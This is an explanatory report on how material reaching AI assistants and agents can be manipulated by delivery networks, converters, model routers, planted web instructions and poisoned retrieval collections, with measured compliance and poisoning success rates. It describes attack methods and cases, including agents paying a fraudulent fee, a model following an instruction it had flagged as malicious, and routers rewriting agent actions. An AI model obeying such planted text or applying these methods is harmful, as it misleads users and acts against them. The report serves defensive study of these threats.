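# Manipulation of what AI systems read and see through the channels that deliver it

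## Who stands between a source and an AI reader

Instead of opening a web page or document themselves, many people now ask an AI assistant, an AI search tool or an agent (a program in which a language model takes a series of actions, such as searching, opening files and running commands) and rely on what comes back. These systems are AI intermediaries, which read or view material and give a person a summary, answer or action based on it. The material seldom goes straight from its author to the model, because other companies copy it, place advertisements in it, rank it, convert it and forward it. A channel is any service that carries material from its source to an AI intermediary and could change it on the way. A channel operator is whoever runs a channel or has taken it over, and can alter what many AI readers receive without touching the publisher's server, the model or the user's computer.

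### From the publisher's server to the answer

Suppose a parent asks an assistant whether the maker of a certain pressure cooker has recalled it. A consumer magazine keeps a list of recalls on its website. The magazine is the publisher, and it stores the master copy of the list on its own machine, the origin server.

The assistant's request may never reach the origin server. A content delivery network (CDN) is a company with servers in many places that keeps copies of other people's pages and answers visitors from a server near them. When it has no copy, it fetches one from the origin server. *Fine-grained CDN Delegation* (Thompson, Sadeghi Jahromi and Abdou, 2025) puts the number of websites that rely on CDNs at about 55 million. In HTTP Archive's *CDN* (2025), a survey of popular websites, CDNs supplied 35% of the basic page files overall and 71% for the 1,000 most visited sites. CDNs also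 compress pages, add technical headers and sometimes transform the content.

The magazine also sells advertising. An advertising network fills the slots the publisher leaves open on the page, normally from its own servers and often with material that nobody at the magazine has seen. An AI intermediary that reads the whole page can read the advertisement too.

The assistant has to find the list before it can read it. It may search an index, which is a stored and ranked record of pages across the web, or a retrieval collection, which is a narrower store such as one company's manuals. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches passages from a collection or the web and gives them to the model to use in answering a question. The operator of the index or collection controls which passages the model gets and in what order. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*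 (2026) describes attacks on how evidence is created, stored, retrieved and ranked. In some of these, attackers write documents only to get in the way of the correct ones.

Next, a format converter turns the web page, spreadsheet or slide deck into text that a model can read cheaply. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) describes a budget spreadsheet that stores a total of 1,000,000 but displays it in thousands, so a person sees $1,000. Several common converters ignore the display setting and give the model the stored million. Li examined ten widely used converters for office documents and found 19 places in the file formats where at least one converter passed on text that a person cannot see, and 12 where at least one dropped text that a person can see. Giving the model a picture of each page avoids much of this problem but costs roughly a hundred times as much.

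A delivery network can also convert the pages it delivers. *Markdown for Agents* describes a feature that Cloudflare, the largest such network, introduced in February 2026. It converts a customer's pages into a plainer text format whenever an AI reader asks for it. The conversion cut one of Cloudflare's blog posts from 16,180 tokens (the word fragments that models read) to 3,150. The publisher chooses whether to turn the feature on, and its purpose is to save money.

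If the assistant is an agent, it may also consult a tool server, a program that answers requests from models. For example, it might use one to look up the cooker's model number in a recall database. The model writes the request, and the agent's software sends it and returns the result to the model as more text to read.

The last party on the path is the model router. It sits between the assistant's software and the company that runs the model, picks an account with that company, forwards the request and relays the reply. Developers use routers to reach many models through one connection. *AEX* (2026) lists other components that may sit between the software and the model company, including software that adds default settings or policy text to a request. Unlike the other channels, a router carries the finished answer as well as the question. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu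 and colleagues, 2026), an agent cannot tell from outside whether the router returned the model's exact reply or a substitute.

Few questions pass through all seven parties. A file a user uploads may not go through the delivery and advertising networks, and a model company's own app doesn't need an outside router.

### What the padlock covers

The padlock that browsers show beside a web address means that the connection is encrypted and that the server has presented a certificate, a digital document which proves that it may answer for the name in the address. Someone other than the publisher may still run the server.

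To answer in the magazine's name, a delivery network needs a certificate or similar credential that is valid for the magazine's address. Thompson and colleagues describe three common ways to get one. The magazine can give the network its own certificate and secret key. The network can list the magazine's address on its own certificate, along with those of other customers. Or the magazine can keep its key and sign a credential for the network that lasts seven days by default. In all three cases, the visitor's encrypted connection ends at the delivery network.

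A content delivery network decrypts the visitor's request. If it has to fetch the page, it opens a second connection to the origin server, receives the page and encrypts it again for the visitor. Cloudflare's *Encryption modes*, a page of customer documentation, shows both connections and describes the customer's options for protecting the second. In one mode Cloudflare leaves the second connection unencrypted, and in another it encrypts the connection without checking the origin server's certificate. The company recommends stronger settings where the customer's server supports them. A visitor can see a valid padlock in all of these modes.

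The page is ordinary, editable text between the two connections. *Stickler* (2015) pointed out that a visitor therefore cannot tell whether a network has delivered the page faithfully or modified it. *Quantifying User Password Exposure to Third-Party CDNs* (2023) makes the same point about private data that passes through. An AI intermediary that fetches a page over an encrypted connection is no better able to tell than a browser. A router ends and reopens connections much as these networks do.

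All this concerns what a delivery network can do. Publishers hire these companies to answer requests in the publisher's name, and a network that customers caught rewriting pages would have a lot to lose. But Thompson and colleagues also count an intruder inside the network as an adversary, and the risk of losing customers would not deter an intruder.

### Instructions, falsehoods and gaps

Someone who wants the parent to believe that the cooker is safe has three options. The first is indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that a model will read so that it obeys them instead of its user. For example, they could add a sentence to the page telling the assistant to report that there has been no recall. The second is content falsification, which means changing the facts in the material without giving the model any instruction. Changing one digit of the cooker's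 model number would be enough. The third is omission, which means withholding material so that the model draws a wrong conclusion from what is left. They could remove the cooker's entry from the list and leave every other entry correct.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) were the first to describe indirect prompt injection, in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly pictured an attacker typing into the chat window. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that a model receives its user's request and the pages it retrieves as the same kind of text, which blurs the line between data and instructions and lets a stranger remotely plant commands in those pages. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems, and warned that models were becoming an "easy-to-manipulate, intermediate layer between users and information" and that planted commands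 could make a model give false summaries or hide particular sources.

Much of the defensive work since then has aimed to lower the compliance rate, the share of trials in which an assistant follows an instruction planted in what it reads. At a compliance rate of zero, the assistant could still give the parent a wrong model number, because its job is to answer from the material, and a wrong number in that material is not an instruction it can refuse.

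Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, measured how much a plain falsehood in search results can reduce a model's accuracy. They generated four imaginary webs with 15,476 articles in all, and wrote questions that a model could answer only by searching them. In half of the runs, they placed one false but plausible article at the top of the first set of search results. All the true articles remained available, and each agent could search and read for up to 100 rounds. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 48.4% to 16.7%. GPT-5 searched only slightly more, averaging 6.61 tool calls per question with the false article and 6.45 without it. The accuracy of people using the same search tool fell from 98% to 93%, though that sample was small and meant only to show that the questions were answerable.

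Those models are more than a year old, and the size of the drop may differ in their successors, but the weakness remains. In a study published in November 2026, Li tested four chat assistants and four coding agents on five kinds of office document that contained no instructions. Each system was misled by at least one kind. Documents whose stored and displayed numbers didn't match misled all four assistants and three of the four agents in at least nine out of ten trials.

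Omissions are even harder to notice. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), Fu and colleagues gave models an original text and a shortened copy and asked what was missing. Models did badly, although a very simple comparison would have solved the task. One explanation is that attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate pieces of text to each other, can only work on text that is present. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar pattern in AI checks of clinical notes. A verification panel upheld 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. The parent's assistant is in a worse position than these models because it has no original to compare with and no reason to suspect a gap.

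The three kinds are not perfectly distinct. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) describes an attack that adds a single true sentence, such as a real limitation of a medical study, which leads the agent to discard a conclusion that the full evidence supports. The sentence contains no command, and the original evidence stays in place. Counting the best of ten attempts, the attack succeeded 54.9% of the time on average against proprietary models and 80.0% against models whose weights anyone can download.

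### One page or a whole channel

Anyone can publish a misleading page without breaking into anything, but the page then has to compete with others for a place in the search results. Shah and Ozgur placed theirs directly at the top, a position that a real attacker would have to win, buy or take by compromising the search system.

A channel operator starts with more coverage than the owner of a single page, meaning that it can alter a larger share of an AI intermediary's input. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) varies coverage by making one, three or five of every ten passages the agent retrieves malicious. The owner of a single page will usually supply one passage at most. HTTP Archive found that Cloudflare served 58% of the basic page files that came through any delivery network. That works out at about a fifth of all the basic page files in its sample, which leans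 towards popular sites and so does not measure market share. A router carries everything that its customers exchange with the model.

An intermediary's second advantage is that it can choose whom to deceive. Cloaking means serving AI readers or crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) a different version of a page from the one people see. A website's owner can do this only on that website. A delivery network sees the requests to all its customers' sites and could single out AI readers on any of them, while the publisher would find the page unchanged on the origin server. Similarly, Xie and colleagues describe a malicious router that changes replies only when a chosen keyword appears or a chosen request count is reached, so an auditor who sends a limited number of test questions sees normal behaviour.

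A shared channel can also make agreement between sources misleading. In Shah and Ozgur's imaginary webs, several independent articles supported each true claim, while the false claim typically appeared in one, a difference that a careful reader could use. But suppose the assistant checks the magazine's list against a newspaper and a shop, and all three use the same delivery network, or the assistant reads all three through the same converter. The channel operator can put the same error into each, so their agreement gives the parent little evidence that the list is correct. This limits the value of a consistency check, which compares what different requesters receive or what different sources say, unless the comparison includes something obtained outside the shared channel. A provenance check instead tests who produced an item and whether it has been changed since, for example with a digital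 signature.

### Six classes of agent trap

*AI Agent Traps*, published by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind in March 2026, is the broadest classification of these dangers so far. It sorts hostile content into six classes by the part of an agent's operation that it targets, not by who controls the delivery, so the last column below is inferred from what each channel handles.

| Class | Target | What the trap does | Within a channel operator's reach? |
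|---|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Places commands where software reads them and people do not see them | Yes, for delivery networks, advertising networks and converters |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slants wording and framing to bias the agent's conclusion | Yes, by rewording material in transit |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | Corrupts retrieval collections, stored memories or the examples an agent learns from | Yes, directly for whoever runs the collection, and indirectly when a crawler stores an altered page |
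| Behavioural control | Action | Commands the agent to drop its safeguards, leak data or start hostile sub-agents | Yes, and a router can rewrite the agent's actions itself |
| Systemic | Many agents at once | Sets off harmful collective behaviour, such as a rush on one resource | Partly; wide coverage helps, but creating fake agents requires no channel |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human supervisor | Uses the agent's output to tire or mislead the person who approves its work | Yes in principle, most directly for a router |

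A planted command works only if the model obeys it, but the router in the fourth row can change a command after the model has written a legitimate request to run it and before the request reaches the user's machine. Xie and colleagues note that one such change is enough to run an attacker's code on a developer's computer, however rarely the model obeys planted commands.

The evidence for the six classes is uneven. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* quotes Franklin as saying that every type has documented proof-of-concept attacks, but the paper itself describes the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes as more theoretical. The paper's description is safer to rely on because the early results it cites for those two classes are thin.

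Omission has no clear place in the scheme. Franklin and colleagues define a trap as a content element embedded in a web page or other digital resource, and none of their sub-types consists of removing content. If a delivery network dropped the cooker from the recall list, it would not have set a trap in their sense, but the parent would still get the wrong answer.

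## Hidden instructions on the open web and how often models obey them

Someone who controls no channel can still publish a web page that contains instructions for AI readers. Their position is weak because an assistant may never fetch the page, and a model that reads it may ignore the instructions. Until recently, the evidence on such attempts was mostly attacks that researchers had staged, plus anecdotes about job applicants who hid messages to screening software in their CVs. In 2026, several teams searched the live web for planted instructions, and two also tested how models responded to the ones they found.

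### A count of planted instructions

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, made the most detailed count so far of hidden instructions on the web. They processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. That half contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Running that many pages through a language model would have cost too much, so they searched for telltale phrases instead. They took phrases from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations, then varied the verbs and nouns to produce a list of 3,963. They also searched for these phrases in Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines and so find servers that no web page links to.

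A page that contains a matching phrase may not be an attack, since a tutorial on prompt injection contains the same words. The search produced 31,206 matches. The team grouped those that shared a phrase, a surrounding passage and a position in the page, then labelled a random sample of 1,000 from these groups to learn what harmless matches look like. They applied those labels to similar cases, opened representative pages in a browser and read the remaining matches one by one. Two reviewers divided the work, and the team cross-checked 200 entries from each. They confirmed 15,387 matches as prompt injections, about half of the total.

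Before a server sends a page, it sends a few lines of technical information called response headers, which browsers do not display. The team accepted every match in a header without further inspection, assuming that such phrases have no normal use there. The assumption is reasonable, but 7,887 instances, just over half of the total, depend on it.

The 15,387 instances were on 11,722 pages across 2,042 hosts. These totals cannot show how common planted instructions are, because the collection includes only those Censys and Shodan results that matched a phrase. Common Crawl gives a fairer rate, with instances on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages (about one in 124,000) and 285 of 24.8 million hosts (about one in 87,000).

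A few websites account for much of the page count. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instances into 363 templates and found that 54 of them covered 95% of the instances. One template appeared on 1,463 pages at two hosts. A website operator can add the same line to every page by changing one server setting, so thousands of instances may come from a much smaller number of decisions.

The true number is certainly higher. A phrase search misses instructions in other languages, in unusual wording or inside pictures. Common Crawl leaves out most pages behind a login and would also miss cloaked instructions.

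### Who plants them and why

In the Common Crawl data, website owners placed 80.6% of the instances on their own sites. Another 17.6% appeared in material that other people supply to a platform, such as job listings, and 1.8% in comments and similar posts. Khodayari and colleagues grouped the instructions by meaning and then labelled each group by hand with one or more aims, so the figures for aims below add up to more than the total.

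| Aim | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make an automated visitor reveal itself | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

The largest group is less alarming than its label suggests. Of its 8,894 instances, 8,469 call for useless output, such as random numbers or endless repetition, and are aimed mainly at crawlers and scrapers. A site owner who resents having pages copied for AI training has an obvious motive to write one. Only 157 instances in the group contain destructive commands. Instructions meant to change what people are told about a product or a source, which are the closest to this report's concerns, make up about a tenth of all the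 instructions found.

Around 70% of the instances were in parts of the page that browsers do not display, such as headers, metadata and comments in the code. The other 4,608 were in ordinary page elements, and the team reloaded those pages in January 2026 to see whether a person could read them. Styling hid 2,703 of these instances, and 236 were visible. Nearly all the rest had disappeared, possibly because the owner had edited the page or the site served different content to an automated browser. Counting both kinds of concealment, about 87% of all instances were invisible to people. Concealment alone does not show bad intent, because a notice addressed to crawlers does not need to appear on screen.

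The instructions also often stay online for months. Among affected pages with an earlier copy in the Internet Archive, 93% already carried an instruction three months before, 77% six months before and 66% a year before. Instructions are rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites and most concentrated on sites ranked between 100,000th and one millionth.

### Why other searches give a different picture

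Google searched Common Crawl too, and described the results in a 2026 blog post, *AI threats in the wild*. Its analysts searched for phrases common in hidden instructions, had the company's Gemini model judge whether each suspicious passage fit the page's subject, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, advice to AI summarisers, self-promotion, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete a user's files. Most of the attempts at theft or destruction looked like experiments or practical jokes by individual site owners, and few used the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

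Google also repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found 32% more cases in the malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025. It published no totals, so the increase could be thousands of pages or a few dozen. The persistence figures from Khodayari and colleagues can't show how large it was, because they trace back only pages that carried an instruction in October 2025 and leave out those whose owners had removed one earlier. Both teams looked mostly at static pages and could see little of social media, where Google notes that people have also observed injections.

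Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026. It draws on telemetry, the data that the company's systems collect about web traffic and web pages. It describes twelve cases, including forced donations and purchases and an imitation of a betting site, and separately examines a page that tried to get a fraudulent advertisement past an AI reviewer. It also lists 22 techniques for embedding and phrasing instructions. It gives percentages for its whole collection but not the number of pages in it.

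Those percentages differ widely from the ones in Common Crawl. Data destruction was the aim in 14.2% of Unit 42's cases, while destructive commands made up about 1% of the instances that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed. The instruction was in visible text in 37.8% of Unit 42's cases, compared with fewer than 2% of the confirmed Common Crawl instances. Part of the gap must come from what each group collected. A security company's systems look for threats to its customers, so they are less likely to record large numbers of copyright notices addressed to crawlers. Unit 42's categories also do not include response headers, which supplied half of Khodayari and colleagues' total. The two groups also use "visible" differently. Unit 42 applies the word to text in a footer that few people would notice, while Khodayari and colleagues tested how each element appeared in a browser.

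It is harder to say whether anyone is organising this. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint's researchers thought that templates shared across several domains pointed to organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues saw the same repetition but concluded only that the practice is becoming routine. People copying amusing lines from each other would also produce shared templates.

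There is now better evidence for fraud. Unit 42's twelve cases include a site that tried to make agents buy running shoes. Zscaler, a third security company, traced that site and nine others to a single account on GitHub, a platform for sharing code (*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, July 2026). The others posed as services for such things as restaurant bookings, visas and image rights. So at least one person or group has been producing multiple sites of this kind.

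### What thirteen models did with the instructions

To test whether models obey these instructions, Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 distinct ones at random from their collection, each with a page that contained it. They asked 13 models to summarise every page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials, and checked each answer by hand. They counted an instruction as successful in a trial if the model followed it instead of summarising the page.

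The four formats were plain text without markup, the page's HTML code, the raw response with its headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser renders it. Models followed the instruction in 3.9% of the plain-text trials, 1.1% of those with HTML or a snapshot, and 0.2% of those with the raw response. The team thinks code and structure help a model notice that a passage is in an odd place, while in plain text it looks like any other sentence. If so, a converter that turns pages into plain text to save money may also make models follow such instructions more often, even if no one has tampered with the converter.

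But some of the low figures come from models that failed to produce a usable summary, which does not show that they resisted the instruction. HTML and raw responses are long, and many exceeded what the smaller models could take in. Errors spoiled 20.3% of the HTML trials and 25.8% of the raw-response trials, compared with 0.7% of the plain-text trials.

The often-quoted compliance figure of 8% is for the three smallest models reading plain text. The other groups of models complied in 2.4% to 3.4% of plain-text trials. Across all formats, the rate was 4.2% for small models, 1.2% for large open ones, and 0.6% for both the medium-sized models and the two closed ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a small ByteDance model. The closed models complied in five of 800 trials, so their rate could easily have come out at half or double that.

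The closed models pointed out the planted instruction in 25.1% of trials, and the small models did so in 4.8%. In six trials a model identified the instruction as malicious but followed it anyway, for instance by warning about the page and then producing the output the instruction specified.

These rates are for instructions that people have actually planted, most of which are crude. According to Khodayari and colleagues, 99% simply tell the model to drop its task and do another. Some of the sampled instructions probably never reached the model in the plain-text trials, because stripping a page to its text discards the headers. The rate for instructions that did reach it could therefore be somewhat higher. The trials also involved no tools, so they did not measure how often an agent would act on the instructions.

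### Instructions that fit the task

Zscaler tested agents that could take actions on two fraudulent sites it had found in use. The first posed as documentation for a piece of programming software. Its makers had filled it with search terms so that agents looking for the software would find it. Text hidden from human visitors presented a three-dollar licence fee as the normal way to clear an error message. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, with no spending limit but no real money, and ran it with each of 26 models. Four made the payment: two of Meta's Llama models, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

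Four in 26 is about 15%, but this is a share of models and can't be compared directly with a share of trials. The result still suggests that the crude instructions in Common Crawl understate what a careful writer can do. Developers' agents routinely install software and obtain keys, so a small fee looks like part of the job. Nobody has shown that the site deceived a real agent. The cryptocurrency account named on the site had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, and Zscaler thinks the account may have been used in earlier frauds. The site also showed its payment buttons to human visitors.

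The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions for models to treat it as the official address. This time the agent had to decide which addresses to trust. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when Zscaler also supplied the content of the real site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the agent saw it beside other sources but without the real site, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the agent saw it alone.

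Having a genuine page for comparison protected every model. This is encouraging for users facing an adversary who can only publish pages, but an adversary who controls the channel that delivers the genuine page could change it too.

The DeBank test also shows how hard it can be to tell what fooled a model. Besides the hidden instruction, the fake site carried false metadata that named the real company as its publisher. Zscaler did not report a run without the instruction, so the false information may have contributed as much to the two errors as the instruction did. The licence fee raises the same problem because it combines a false claim about what the software needs with an instruction to pay.

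### The odds for one page and for every page

The chance that a planted instruction changes what a model does with a page is the exposure, meaning the chance that the page contains an instruction, multiplied by the compliance rate:

chance per page = exposure × compliance rate

A page picked at random from Common Crawl has a 1 in 124,000 chance of containing a hidden instruction. At the highest compliance rate in the trials, 8%, the chance that a model reading the page obeys such an instruction is about 1 in 1.6 million. The table repeats the calculation with two lower rates from the same trials, and then for an adversary who puts an instruction in every page the model reads.

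| Models and formats | Compliance rate | Random page | Every page altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, plain text | 8% | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 12.5 |
| All 13 models, all formats | 1.6% | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 64 |
| Two closed models, all formats | 0.6% | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 160 |

In the last column the exposure is 1, so only a low compliance rate protects the user. The odds of success are 124,000 times as high, although the instructions are no better written. If AI readers fetched a million pages a day and used models like the two closed ones, instructions scattered over the web as they are now would succeed about once every three weeks. A channel operator who altered all million pages would succeed about 6,000 times a day.

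The calculation makes several simplifications, which bias it in different directions. Assistants read pages that a search engine ranks highly rather than random ones, and planted instructions are rarer on popular sites, which lowers the exposure. Exposure can be far higher for a particular question, as when the makers of the fake documentation aimed for the top of one set of search results. The count of affected pages is also a lower bound. But most of the instructions counted would do the reader no harm beyond a spoiled summary, so a random page is less likely to cause harm than the table suggests.

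The odds in the last column hold only if a channel operator uses the same crude instructions as everyone else and has complete coverage. Such an operator would have the resources to write better instructions, and even the largest content delivery network served only about a fifth of the basic page files in HTTP Archive's sample. With an exposure of one fifth, the odds for the closed models would be 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 160, which is still about 25,000 times the odds for a random page.

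The table gives compliance rates per page, but an assistant may read dozens of pages for one task. If each page carried an independent 0.6% chance of compliance, an assistant that read 20 altered pages would follow at least one instruction about 12% of the time. Tests by one of the model companies show that real attempts are not independent.

### How far newer models resist

In February 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.6 on how attack success changes with repeated attempts. VentureBeat reported that in a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. On a graphical interface, where the model operates a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

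If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have passed a 78.6% success rate by the eighth attempt. They needed 200, which suggests that almost every attempt failed in some situations, while attackers succeeded quickly in others. An average compliance rate hides this variation. For a user, most tasks may be safer than the average and a few much more dangerous, with no easy way to tell which. The variation also means that the 12% above is probably too high.

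Opus 4.6 is several releases old and Anthropic's later models are more resistant, so its figures are better evidence of how setting and persistence matter than of how resistant current models are. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the safety report issued with the model, gives more recent figures. OpenAI tested the model against indirect prompt injections from an automated attacker called GPT-Red. GPT-6 Astra failed to withstand 0.21% of them, compared with 3.77% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has also retired two older prompt-injection tests because recent models pass them almost perfectly.

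A failure rate of 0.21% is real progress, and it may be nearly enough against an adversary who can only publish pages. With an exposure of 1 in 124,000, the odds of a successful attack are about 1 in 59 million. But a channel operator who reaches a million pages a day would still succeed about 2,100 times a day.

Both of those numbers depend on the 0.21% rate, which may be too low. OpenAI also uses the GPT-Red approach to train its models, so the test may favour the kinds of attack that the model has learned to resist, and a different attacker could succeed more often. Many defences that did well in fixed tests have failed once researchers adapted their attacks to them.

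Model training is only one of the defenses in use. Unit 42 describes spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from the user's request, and the instruction hierarchy, which trains a model to rank commands by their source. Google combines a hardened model with separate detectors for malicious instructions and safeguards in the surrounding software. Different layers may catch different attacks. Spotlighting, the instruction hierarchy and the training that OpenAI reports make models less likely to obey hidden instructions, but they can't guarantee that a model never will.

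### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

Another approach assumes that a model will sometimes obey injected instructions and limits the harm that can result. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. CaMeL divides the work between two models. The first reads the user's request, but not the web pages or emails needed to carry it out, and writes a short program that lists the steps. The second reads the untrusted material and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or an address, but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software then runs the program. It records where each piece of data came from and checks that record against a set of rules before taking any action with consequences. A rule might allow the agent to send a private document only to people who already have access to it.

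Suppose the parent from the earlier example asks an agent to check whether the pressure cooker is on the magazine's recall list and, if it is, to write to the shop for a refund. The first model plans the steps: fetch the list, ask the second model whether the cooker is on it, and if so, message the shop. Someone has planted an instruction in the page to forward the parent's order history to a stranger. The second model reads the instruction and may even try to follow it, but it cannot send anything and the plan has no step for forwarding the history, so the attack fails even at a compliance rate of 100%.

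The same separation would usually have prevented payment of the licence fee in Zscaler's case, because a plan to fix a programming error, written before the agent opened the fake documentation, would not include a payment. It helps less when the user wants to buy something, because the plan must then include a payment, and the agent needs rules about whom it may pay and how much.

With this protection, the first model must plan without seeing the material, which is awkward when the right next step depends on what a page says. Somebody also has to write the rules, and if they make the agent ask for permission too often, the user may start approving everything. A simpler arrangement gives the model that reads the web no tools and lets it only report, roughly as a plain AI search engine does. This rules out many of the uses people want agents for.

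Neither arrangement ensures that the answer is correct. If someone has changed one digit of the cooker's model number in the recall list, the second model reads the list accurately and reports that the cooker is not on it. The program, also working correctly, sends no message to the shop, and the agent tells the parent that there has been no recall. The software had nothing to block, because no planted text tried to take control. It may have recorded correctly that the answer came from the magazine's page, but that record would not reveal the error.

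A planted instruction can do the same damage by changing only the answer. Text that tells the reading model to report "no recall" changes one value the program expects from that page, without adding a step or sending data anywhere. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL does not try to stop attacks that affect only the text a user reads, such as one that makes an assistant summarise an email wrongly.

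So the compliance rate, the last protection left in the worked example, applies only to adversaries who give instructions. If an adversary changes the facts instead, the relevant rate is how often a model repeats a false statement from a source it has no reason to doubt. Shah and Ozgur's experiment with a single false article suggests that this rate is far higher than any of the compliance rates above.

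## Poisoned retrieval collections and the Pravda network

Someone who controls none of the channels that deliver information to a model can still try to mislead it by adding false material to whatever an AI intermediary searches, which may be a company's retrieval collection or the open web. In laboratory tests, five false passages among millions were enough to mislead a model. Outside the laboratory, the most closely studied attempt is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in enormous quantities. Researchers who tested chatbots on the network's claims have reported failure rates from 5% to 33%. The rates differ mostly because the researchers asked different questions and counted different things.

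### What a false passage has to do

In a RAG system, the retriever chooses which passages the model will read. It turns the question and every passage in the collection into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, scores how similar each passage is to the question, and gives the model the few with the highest scores. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a false passage must meet for an attack to succeed: the retriever must select it (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the adversary's chosen answer after reading it (the generation condition).

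Meeting only one condition is not enough. When the team planted text that resembled the question but contained no false answer, the retriever selected it every time, yet the model gave the chosen answer to at most 6% of the questions. Text that stated the falsehood but was not written to match the question did better. On one collection, it made up about half of the passages the model read, and the model gave the chosen answer 69% of the time.

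The main experiment used three public collections, two of Wikipedia passages (2.7 million and 5.2 million) and one of 8.8 million passages from web pages. For each collection, the team picked 100 questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five false passages per question. The attacker could not see the collection or send test questions to the retriever or the model. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the chosen wrong answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions, respectively. With GPT-4, the rates were 97%, 93% and 92%.

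Five passages in 2.7 million is about one in 540,000, so the false share of the collection hardly mattered. The false share of what the model read mattered a great deal. The retriever normally supplied five passages, and Zou and colleagues varied how many of them were false:

| False passages among the five | Wikipedia, 2.7 million | Wikipedia, 5.2 million | Web pages, 8.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
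| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single false passage beside four genuine ones produced the attacker's chosen answer about half the time. A genuine passage may be on the right subject and still not answer the question. Even without an attack, the system answered only 70% to 83% of the questions correctly. The false passage always offers an answer, so it may be the only passage that does, or one of only a few.

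Retrieving more passages weakened the attack but did not stop it. When the retriever supplied 50 passages, about five of them false, the attack still succeeded for 41% of the questions on the larger Wikipedia collection. Other users would not have noticed the attack. When the team asked 1,000 unrelated questions, the false passages appeared in the results for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers.

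Zou and colleagues also tried planting instructions instead of false facts. These succeeded for 62% of the questions on the smaller Wikipedia collection, compared with 97% for the false facts, partly because the retriever selected the instructions less often.

The retrieval condition is the harder one for an outsider to meet on a real search engine, because the engine also weighs a site's reputation and links. Whoever runs the index or the collection can bypass this condition and make all five passages false.

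### Later tests and research agents

PaLM 2 and GPT-4 are several generations old, but later work has not solved the problem. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) used only one planted passage per question and still outperformed earlier attacks. *MIRAGE* (Eletter et al., 2026) tested several commercial and open-weight models on questions that need long answers and found that false passages severely reduced the accuracy of ordinary RAG. It also proposes a method of answering that tolerates some false passages.

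Agents that run their own searches have the same weakness. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* reports that search agents in controlled tests gave exactly the answer the attacker wanted for about 80% of queries. The figure fell to nearly 25% when the researchers added more than 100,000 clean documents. A drop is expected under the two conditions, because clean documents compete with poisoned ones for places among the results the agent reads.

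An attacker may not need to get a new page retrieved if they can add text to one that AI systems already retrieve. Hal Triedman, Tingwei Zhang and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell Tech studied deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report from the results. Indicator's *How to poison AI research agents* reports their finding that these agents often rely on the same handful of Reddit and Wikipedia pages for a topic, however the user words the question. Adding as few as 13 words to one of those pages led agents to recommend a product, app or investment that does not exist.

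The researchers in these experiments chose both the question and the lie, and they often chose lies that nobody had contradicted, such as claims about a newly invented cryptocurrency. An adversary spreading political propaganda has a harder task, because journalists and fact-checkers write about the same events.

### Two audits of the same network

According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the Pravda network began in April 2022 and by early 2025 had about 150 web domains aimed at 49 countries. The network, which has no connection with the website Pravda.ru, publishes only material copied or translated from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit organisation, estimated its output at 3.6 million articles a year and called the suspected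 tactic "LLM grooming", meaning the mass publication of material so that language models will absorb and repeat it.

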